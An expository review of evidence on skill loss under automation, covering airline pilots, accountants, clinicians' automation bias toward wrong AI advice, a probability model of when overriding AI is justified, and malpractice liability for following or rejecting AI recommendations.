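Pilots and accountants have worked with automation for decades, so their experience provides some evidence of long-term effects that short experiments miss. In simulators, airline pilots who had relied on automation for years could still fly a large aircraft by hand, although those with little recent practice flew less well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight and dealing with faulty instruments than they did flying by hand. When one accounting firm withdrew software that had done a complex task for its staff, they could no longer do the task themselves and were still relearning it about two years later.

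### What pilots keep and what they lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one point to the next. The researchers varied the use of the autopilot, which moves the controls, and the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer.

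With the autopilot and flight director both off, the pilots left their assigned course on one of 48 occasions when approaching the airport area. They strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on five of 48, compared with one of 48 when the automation was flying. That difference was not statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate decline. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying this way. The group struggled more when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing their assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 14 of 64 occasions when flying by hand.

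Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in training. All but one could tune the equipment, and all but one could reach the first beacon. After that, many lost track of what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Four pilots failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot finished without a significant error.

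The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step, and how many strayed from their assigned altitude or heading, or came close to stalling.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Strayed or nearly stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
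| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed a problem, but many did not compare the suspect instrument with the others. All five who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, eight pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

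These results do not show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them the same way before they came to rely on automation. The faults might have been hard for any pilot. The researchers had also told the copilot not to point out mistakes, which a second pilot in a real cockpit would have been free to do.

The pilots had also practised some skills more than others. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but none practised navigating by beacon. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment which suggests that uneven practice cannot explain the whole difference. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them from flying for four months, so their flying skills all went unused for the same length of time. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well,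 but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

Airline pilots, unlike those in the 1971 experiment, can keep some of their cognitive skills in use by following what the automation does. Casner and colleagues asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had drifted from the flight 20% of the time when the automation was flying, compared with 7% when they flew with the autopilot and flight director off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but the group was so small that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

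Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the skills it replaces. The reverse is also possible, since a pilot with a weak grasp of navigation may find it harder to stay interested in what the computer is doing. They recommend more practice and doubt that people can learn to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

### Hand-flying also gets rusty

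Other simulator studies show that hand-flying does suffer from lack of practice. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave airline pilots a demanding hand-flying task, and an examiner judged that a significant proportion of them flew poorly. Their performance depended more on how much they had flown by hand recently than over their whole careers. Airspeed control was among the skills affected.

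Ebbatson also analysed how the pilots moved the controls and found differences that the aircraft's path alone did not show. A pilot might, for example, stay on course only by making constant corrections. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations in course, speed and altitude, so they could have missed this kind of decline. They do accept that hand-flying becomes rusty, citing a 2010 article by Ebbatson and three co-authors.

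*Flying the Needles* compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul routes. The long-haul pilots, who generally make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) also found that practice and training affected how well 57 Airbus pilots flew without automated guidance.

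These studies are consistent with the finding that hand-flying skill lasts better than the reasoning that goes with it, but they show that the skill still needs some practice. They also give some reason to expect that a rusty pilot would improve by flying by hand again. However, they compared pilots who had practised with others who had not, so they cannot show how quickly that would happen, particularly as the researchers did not assign the pilots' routes.

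### An accident and the rules on practice

Ebbatson describes a landing accident at East Midlands Airport in England, which British investigators reported on in 2002. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly the approach by hand in fairly good weather. They forgot to select the flight director's approach mode, so it did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft was slightly too high. They then switched the flight director off and continued on basic instruments.

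The crew had enough distance left to correct the mistake, but the pilot could not hold a steady approach and let the speed fall too far. To slow the descent just before landing, the pilot raised the nose unusually high, and the tail struck the runway, causing substantial structural damage. The investigators found that the aircraft had been in working order before the accident and named the pilot's inadequate manual flying skill as a significant contributory factor.

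The accident fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people to take over when something has already gone wrong. But the investigators' finding does not show that automation had eroded the pilot's skill, because someone who had never flown well by hand could have made the same mistakes.

Regulators had long restricted how much time pilots could go without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, American rules let a pilot fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but by instruments after no more than six months. They trace this difference to early research on which skills fade fastest. However, a busy airline pilot can easily meet such limits while the automation does most of the flying.

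Later accidents led to rules aimed more directly at manual skill. In 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, after the captain responded wrongly to a stall warning. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to promote hand-flying when conditions were suitable. It also required them to train pilots in simulators to fly arrivals and departures by hand, cope with unreliable airspeed readings and recover from a full stall. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

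### The accountants who lost their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants used specialised software to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery, which lose value over several years. Tax and accounting rules often treat that loss differently, and untracked differences can accumulate until the figures no longer match. The software did the calculations and completed the tax forms, though it was not AI.

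The firm used the software from 2008 to 2015, according to this account. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same case, gives the period as more than a decade.

Nobody noticed the loss of skill because the software was so reliable. The tax authority rarely questioned the software's reports, and when it did, the software suggested a reply, which one accountant copied and pasted. Another recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The software provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants seldom looked at them. The firm relied on one employee to attend outside training and teach the others, whom it never tested. The accountants stopped checking the reports even though they were legally responsible for them.

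In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that left much of this work to the accountants. They could not list all the functions the new system would need, because they did not know everything the old software had done. It had, for example, allocated the differences between tax and accounting values, and nobody did this after the change. The firm discovered the omission months later, when clients and the tax authority asked why the figures did not match. The employee with the most training had left, so the firm had to hire consultants from the old software's supplier to correct the errors.

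To regain their skills, the accountants studied tax rules, worked through old client records and used spreadsheets to reconstruct the software's calculations. They also wrote manuals and solved example cases together, and managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 they were clearly improving, and one accountant said she no longer had to consult the instructions all the time. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based this on interviews and did not test anyone, so it is unclear whether the accountants became as good as before.

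Some of the employees were learning the work for the first time. One accountant had never managed fixed assets without the software, a case of never-skilling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed only three employees for the first report who had used both systems. The researchers also found the problem by chance, during interviews about automation in general. A firm that withdrew similar software without difficulty would have been less likely to attract their attention.

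Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case as a feedback loop. Reliance on the software made the accountants complacent, so they paid less attention to the work and lost skill. The work then became harder to do without the software, which increased their reliance on it. Managers also saw good results and had little reason to enforce training. The explanation does not involve court rulings or professional custom, so the case supports the idea that reliance can reinforce itself but not the claim that liability law drives reliance. The explanation comes from interviews at one firm, and nobody has tested it by changing one part of the loop.

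The accountants' manager was glad his team understood the work again. He still favoured automation, because doing the work by hand used up almost all of the profit.

### Older adults who use technology

Margondai and colleagues cite Benge and Scullin's *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (2025) as evidence against a general loss of ability. Benge and Scullin examined whether a lifetime of digital technology harms the mind, as the "digital dementia" hypothesis predicts, or helps preserve it. All the studies they pooled were observational and covered adults over 50, according to HealthDay's *Digital technology linked to lower rates of cognitive decline in adults* (2025).

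Medical Dialogues' *Meta-Analysis Shows Using Gadgets May Benefit Older Brains* gives an overall odds ratio of 0.42, so the odds of cognitive decline were 58% lower among people who used technology more. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, also reports a hazard ratio of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.84), or a rate of decline about a quarter lower. The association remained after adjustment for factors such as health and socioeconomic status, but this does not prove that technology caused the difference.

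Even if technology does protect the ageing mind, that would reveal little about deskilling, because Benge and Scullin looked at cognitive tests and diagnoses rather than the skills of a particular job. An accountant could do well on a memory test and still not know how to complete a tax report that software had always completed for her. The calculator studies are more relevant because they tested particular mathematical skills, though in pupils who still had teachers.

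### How far the comparison holds

Pilots have stronger safeguards against skill loss than most professionals. Airline pilots typically have to pass a simulator check at least once a year, whereas nobody assessed the accountants' skills. Endoscopists may have their adenoma detection rate measured, but if the figure combines examinations with and without CADe, it can hide a fall in unaided performance. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, and an altitude alarm alerts them to some mistakes within seconds, whereas endoscopists who miss an adenoma are in no danger themselves and get no alarm.

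If pilots lose cognitive skills despite these safeguards, professionals without such safeguards could lose more. But pilots hand over much more of their work than endoscopists do, since an autopilot can fly for hours. A doctor who copies a chatbot's diagnosis into the notes is more like the accountants.

Regular tests also protect only the skills they cover. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect such training repeats a few familiar failures. A hospital that tested endoscopists without CADe would therefore need to include unexpected lesions, especially the kinds the software tends to miss.

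## Whether weaker unaided skill makes wrong AI advice harder to override

An endoscopist whose skill has faded may still disagree with CADe, but she is more likely to be wrong when she does. Simple probability supports this third link in the loop. In experiments, less experienced practitioners also tend to follow wrong AI advice more often than experts do. However, no published study appears to have followed practitioners who lost skill to see whether they then failed to override wrong advice.

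### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose an endoscopist and the software each judge whether a patch is an adenoma. Working alone, she is right with probability p, and the software is right with probability q. Suppose their errors are also independent, so she is just as likely to be wrong when the software is wrong as when it is right.

If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The probability that she is right and the software is wrong is p(1 − q). The probability that the software is right and she is wrong is q(1 − p). Her chance of being right when they disagree is therefore the first figure divided by the sum of the two:

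p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The table applies this to 1,000 patches, of which the software judges 900 correctly.

| | Endoscopist right 85% of the time | Endoscopist right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she is right | 85 | 75 |
| Disagreements in which the software is right | 135 | 225 |
| Her chance of being right when they disagree | 39% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | 1.6 | 3 |

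The software makes 100 errors in both cases. The weaker endoscopist disagrees with 75 of them, not many fewer than the stronger one's 85. But she also disagrees far more often when the software is right, so her disagreement is a less reliable sign that it has made a mistake.

An endoscopist who disagrees with the software needs evidence from the particular case to justify overriding it. The strength of that evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if she were right divided by how probable it would be if the software were right. The more skilled endoscopist starts with odds of 85 to 135 that she is right, so she needs evidence with a ratio of about 1.6 to reach even odds. The weaker one starts with odds of 75 to 225 and needs a ratio of 3.

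Suppose each endoscopist overrides the software only when she sees a particular surface pattern. The pattern appears in 60% of the disagreements in which she is right and 20% of those in which she is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 3. Over 1,000 cases, the more skilled endoscopist makes 51 correct overrides and 27 mistaken ones, raising the accuracy of the final decisions from 90% to 92.4%. The weaker one makes 45 of each, so accuracy stays at 90%. She recognises the pattern as well as her colleague does, but she is less accurate overall, so more of her disagreements with the software are mistaken and the extra wrong overrides cancel the benefit.

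A more accurate AI lowers a practitioner's chance of being right when the two disagree, much as a loss of skill does. If the software's accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, the more skilled endoscopist's chance of being right in a disagreement would fall from 39% to 23%, even though she had lost no skill.

### What the averages leave out

The calculation treats every patch alike, but a practitioner may have information about a case that the software lacks. If CADe is right about only 60% of flat, pale patches, an endoscopist who is right about 75% of them has a 67% chance of being right when the two disagree. She may also have noticed that fluid was covering part of the lens. But to use this information, she has to know where the software performs badly, which may be harder to learn if she seldom forms her own view before looking at its output.

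When she should override the software also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose that leaving an adenoma in place is nine times as bad as removing healthy tissue. She should remove an unmarked patch if there is more than a 10% chance that it is an adenoma, even if it probably isn't one. If the software has marked a patch that she thinks is harmless, she should leave it only if she is more than 90% sure. She could therefore have good reason to remove a patch that the software has not marked, but little reason to ignore its alerts.

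How common adenomas are also matters. The formula combines cases where only the endoscopist suspects an adenoma with cases where only the software does. If one patch in ten is an adenoma, and the endoscopist and the software are each as accurate on adenomas as on healthy tissue, the more skilled endoscopist has about a 7% chance of being right when she alone suspects one. This is below the 10% threshold, so she should leave the patch unless she has further evidence.

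The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study in which an AI suggested diagnoses during simulated appointments. In some appointments, the researchers hid the suggestions from the physician. When a hidden suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of 47 appointments (40%). When physicians could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 (57%), though the difference could have been due to chance.

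A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI may not have deferred to it, so counting shared mistakes can exaggerate deference. Shared mistakes also make the weaker endoscopist's disagreement with the software weaker evidence that the software is wrong. Suppose they were both wrong about 50 patches in 1,000, instead of the 25 expected if their errors were independent. She would then be right in 50 disagreements and wrong in 200, so her chance of being right when they disagree would fall from 25% to 20%.

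### When the AI gives a wrong answer

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

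| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Dratsch said in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, that he had expected wrong predictions to influence less experienced readers in particular, and was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones.

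Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. On the study's measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

The experiment compared the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so the gap does not measure how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. Part of it may reflect how much the right suggestions helped. Sánchez adds that an AI in clinical use would make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that the radiologists knew no patient would suffer if they were wrong. They had also just seen the system get ten mammograms right in a row, so they had some reason to trust it.

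*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans, once with AI and once without it. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal when working alone but 23% with AI. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

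The three groups did about equally well on these scans unaided, but only the very experienced readers were unaffected by the false marks. With 30 ratings per group, this could partly be luck, but it suggests that unaided accuracy differs somewhat from the ability to resist bad advice. Very experienced readers may have seen enough harmless variations in blood vessels to recognise what had misled the software, or they may have been more confident. If confidence explains the difference, a test of unaided performance could miss what matters most for overriding wrong advice.

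Wrong advice from other people can also mislead. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Wrong advice from a senior colleague may therefore be as hard to reject as wrong advice from an AI, although a junior doctor can ask a colleague to explain it.

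### When the AI misses something

An endoscopist who removes a patch the software did not mark is overriding it, and this may be harder than rejecting a false mark because nothing on the screen prompts her to look again. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with a commercial AI system six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes.

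The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers that it failed to mark. Readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers when working alone, but 39% with AI. Unlike the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment, these readers had already shown that they could find many of the cancers without help.

The readers did better with AI on the 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing a median of 39%, compared with 21% when working alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which the AI displayed three false marks. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it.

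Taib and colleagues interpret the missed cancers as a sign of automation bias. The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points when they examined those cancers with AI, at 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47. But this difference was small, and the missed cancers have another possible explanation. All ten readers worked without AI first, and if they had become less inclined to call anything suspicious by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Starting half of the readers with AI would have helped separate the two explanations.

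According to AuntMinnie, the researchers recommend that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks themselves. They also warn against simply adding more marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

The study was too small to show whether the most experienced readers resisted the effect best, but it suggests that years of experience do not prevent it.

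### Whether training helps

One possible safeguard is to teach practitioners how AI goes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had already had such training. Their 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o.

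Half of the physicians received the model's original advice, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed advice also chose the correct diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

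These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some never saw the flawed advice.

Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians in this trial immune to bad advice. Sánchez points out that the training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. No group diagnosed the cases without AI either, so the physicians given flawed advice might have done better or worse alone.

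Warnings about particular cases may help more than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI who consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each answer. The ratings averaged assessments by three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

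This gives some support to the idea that better tools can compensate for weaker skills, because the physicians did better without learning more medicine. But the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and other models might spot such errors more easily than mistakes that language models make on their own. If all the models shared a mistake, the light could turn green beside a wrong answer, and a physician who had learned to rely on the light would have even less reason to doubt that answer.

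### How often practitioners override AI, and how often they are right

In practice, many clinicians regularly overrule AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) studied 119 radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme. The radiologists could choose to use software that tagged some mammograms as normal before they read them. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

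For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist read the mammograms with the software, and the safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156, an override rate of 52%. The accepted alerts led to 204 breast cancer diagnoses. Even if none of the rejected alerts pointed to a cancer, the radiologists' initial judgement would have been wrong in about one in eleven of these disagreements. Rejecting an alert was therefore probably right in most cases, but a wrong rejection could mean missing a cancer.

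Radiologists also recalled women for more tests after the software had tagged their mammograms as normal. Of the 154,891 mammograms with this tag, 8,032 went to a meeting where radiologists discussed doubtful cases. They recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for every cancer, compared with about seven among all the women in the AI group. Not all of these decisions were overrides, because in many cases one of the two radiologists had not used the software and could not see its tag. But they illustrate how overriding a system can be wrong most of the time and still find cancers it missed.

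The radiologists read each mammogram and formed their own view before the safety net could display an alert. This may have made it easier to disagree with the alert than in the mammography experiments, where readers saw the AI's output while they worked. Eisemann and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements, and some of them worked for Vara, which makes the software.

Override rates are lower for software that looks for bleeding in the brain. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, lists rates between 14.7% and 22.7% for seven commercial systems. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether the clinician or the software was right. Sánchez writes that a rate close to zero could mean that clinicians accept everything uncritically, that the system is accurate, that the cases are simple,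 or that the workflow gives clinicians no chance to disagree. A high rate could mean that clinicians are vigilant or that they are irritated by too many alerts.

Some overrides make the decision worse. The Kenyan clinical officers often rejected advice that an expert panel considered sound. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* is a study using videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet. Examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of decisions. When the researchers removed the AI's markings, the examiners were just as accurate but less confident.

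The most detailed evidence on mistaken overrides comes from *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), although this was a test with still images, not a study of patient care. Thirteen clinicians at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 ear images without AI, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI that was right about 95 of them. Yi and colleagues counted a rejection when a clinician's first and final diagnoses both differed from the AI's.

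| Clinicians | Correct alone | Correct with AI | Rejected the AI when it differed from their first diagnosis | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 26 of 76 | 11 of 26 |
| Five senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 30 of 187 | 14 of 30 |
| Five junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 48 of 236 | 8 of 48 |

When junior residents rejected the AI's advice, they were right only one time in six, compared with more than two times in five for the other groups. The clinicians with the weakest unaided skill thus made the least reliable overrides, as the third link predicts. But they rejected 20% of the advice that conflicted with their first diagnosis, slightly more than the senior residents' 16%, so they did not defer the most.

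The published counts also allow a rough check of the formula, although the clinicians chose among three diagnoses instead of two. The professors' first diagnosis must have been right in 12 or 13 of their 76 disagreements with the AI, or about 16% to 17%, and the formula gives 16%. The junior residents' must have been right in 8 to 16 of their 236, or 3% to 7%, and the formula gives 6%.

All three groups were right more often when they rejected the AI's suggestion than they had been across all their disagreements with it, so they had some ability to tell when to overrule it. But they overruled it too often. Even the professors would have done better on this test by accepting every suggestion, and the senior residents scored higher than the professors partly because they accepted more. Deferring more to an AI can improve care when the AI is right 95% of the time and every error counts equally.

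In the second session, clinicians also changed 13 correct diagnoses that had differed from the AI's to wrong ones. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because another 33 correct diagnoses became wrong even though the AI had agreed with them. Each group had only three professors and five residents, so one unusually stubborn or trusting person could also have shifted the results considerably.

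### The missing link between lost skill and failed overrides

The experiments on wrong advice compare people with different amounts of experience, not the same people before and after losing skill. An inexperienced radiologist has not yet learned the skill, whereas an endoscopist who has used CADe for ten years may have lost some of hers but still remember how misleading an image can be. She may also have kept the confidence and seniority that make it easier to disagree. The benefits of experience are therefore consistent with the loop, but they do not establish that experts who lose skill respond to wrong advice as beginners do.

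The studies of lost skill do not test whether that loss makes wrong AI advice harder to override. The Polish colonoscopy study did not test how endoscopists responded when computer-aided detection (CADe) was wrong. Trattner reviews experiments on how people perform after using AI, but none that he describes tests whether those who lost skill later accepted more wrong advice.

Professional guidance sometimes treats the link between deskilling and automation bias as established. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) discuss the two together and warn that people who do not stay actively involved in supervising AI may come to rely on it too much and make more errors. This is plausible, but they present no data that follow practitioners over time to test whether deskilling leads to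 automation bias.

Lost skill might not lead to more deference. The weaker endoscopist in the calculation disagreed with the software on 300 of every 1,000 patches, compared with 220 for her more skilled colleague. She would probably defer more often if she knew that her skill had faded, but otherwise she might keep trusting herself and override the software more often, with worse results. The loop can occur only if practitioners defer more, whether because they notice or suspect their own decline or for some other reason.

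A randomised trial of a year's work with or without AI could test both whether unaided performance falls and whether weaker unaided skill makes wrong AI advice harder to override. After the final unaided measurement, the researchers would give everyone the same AI, which would make a realistic number of errors, including missed findings and false alarms. They would also need to record how often practitioners rejected correct advice, because otherwise someone who had stopped trusting the AI would appear to be good at catching its mistakes.

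Even then, practitioners who had used AI all year might defer more because they had grown used to it being right, rather than because they had lost skill. To separate these causes, the researchers could retrain a randomly chosen half of the AI users without AI until their unaided performance recovered, then test their overrides again. If the retrained users now rejected more of the wrong advice but no more of the right advice, lost skill would be the likely cause. If they deferred as much as before, habit or fear of blame would be a better explanation.

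## Who is held liable for following or overriding AI

Fear of blame could make a doctor defer to AI even if her skill is intact. Malpractice law has traditionally protected doctors who gave standard care, whatever an AI advised. But in experiments, members of the public have generally judged doctors more harshly for overriding AI that was right than for following AI that was wrong. There have been too few negligence cases involving AI to show which mistake courts will punish more.

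### Why the law favoured standard care

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI may recommend the standard dose or a much higher one, its advice may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or override it, which gives eight possible cases.

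There was almost no case law on medical AI in 2019, so Price and colleagues reasoned from general malpractice law. According to Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that a doctor would be liable only if she departed from the standard of care and injured the patient as a result.

The table applies that rule to the eight cases. It assumes that one of the two doses is right for the patient and that a doctor who overrides the AI gives the other one. The last column extends the analysis to a future in which following the AI has become standard care.

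| AI's advice | AI right? | Doctor's response | Injury? | Liable under the 2019 rule? | Liable if following AI is standard care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Follows | No | No | No |
| Standard dose | Yes | Overrides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard dose | No | Follows | Yes | No | No |
| Standard dose | No | Overrides | No | No | No |
| Higher dose | Yes | Follows | No | No | No |
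| Higher dose | Yes | Overrides | Yes | No | Yes |
| Higher dose | No | Follows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Higher dose | No | Overrides | No | No | No |

Under the 2019 rule, a doctor could avoid liability by always giving the standard dose. She would not be liable if the AI recommended that dose and the advice proved wrong, or if she ignored a recommendation for a higher dose that would have been better for the patient. Price and colleagues therefore thought the law encouraged doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, leaving some patients worse off.

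If following the AI became standard care, only two of the eight outcomes would change. A doctor who gave the higher dose on the AI's mistaken advice would no longer be liable, while one who rejected its correct advice to give that dose would become liable. Doctors would then be liable only when they overrode the AI, so following it would always be the legally safest choice, as described in the loop's fourth link.

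Price and colleagues thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care, according to MedTech Dive. They predicted that relying on AI to depart from standard care would probably become a defence "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI" recommendations, HealthExec reports. In the meantime, a doctor whose AI recommended the higher dose might have a defence whichever dose she gave. The law would then give her little reason to defer to the AI, at least in those cases.

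This scheme suits a choice between two doses better than it suits colonoscopy, because no guideline can state whether an endoscopist should remove a particular pale patch. Endoscopists customarily inspect the colon carefully and remove what looks like an adenoma, so a court would ask whether a competent colleague could have judged the patch as she did. Whether the AI had drawn a box around the patch on the screen would be only part of the evidence.

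### Following or rejecting advice on treatment

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the chemotherapy example on a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, so the doctor had either followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

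Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the decision was one that a reasonable doctor could have made. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356. Including everyone did not change the overall result.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The doctors therefore resembled these experts, although few may have served as one.

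| Dose given | AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | High dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High | High dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

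The 2020 ratings conflict with the traditional rule, under which the law should protect a doctor who gives standard care. Participants gave a rating of 4.55 to a doctor's decision to reject the AI's high-dose advice and give the standard dose, but 5.09 to a decision to follow the AI's advice and give five times the standard dose. The AI's agreement raised the rating by about 1.2 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only about 0.7.

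Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but the later American ratings do not support this. By 2023, the AI's agreement added only about 0.4 points, a third of the earlier figure. Participants also gave statistically equivalent ratings to doctors who wrongly followed advice to use the high dose and doctors who wrongly rejected it. The two studies recruited different people and worded the question slightly differently, so part of the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes.

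Participants in all three newer groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of overriding AI, because a doctor who rejected that advice also gave non-standard care, for which she could be liable even if no AI were involved.

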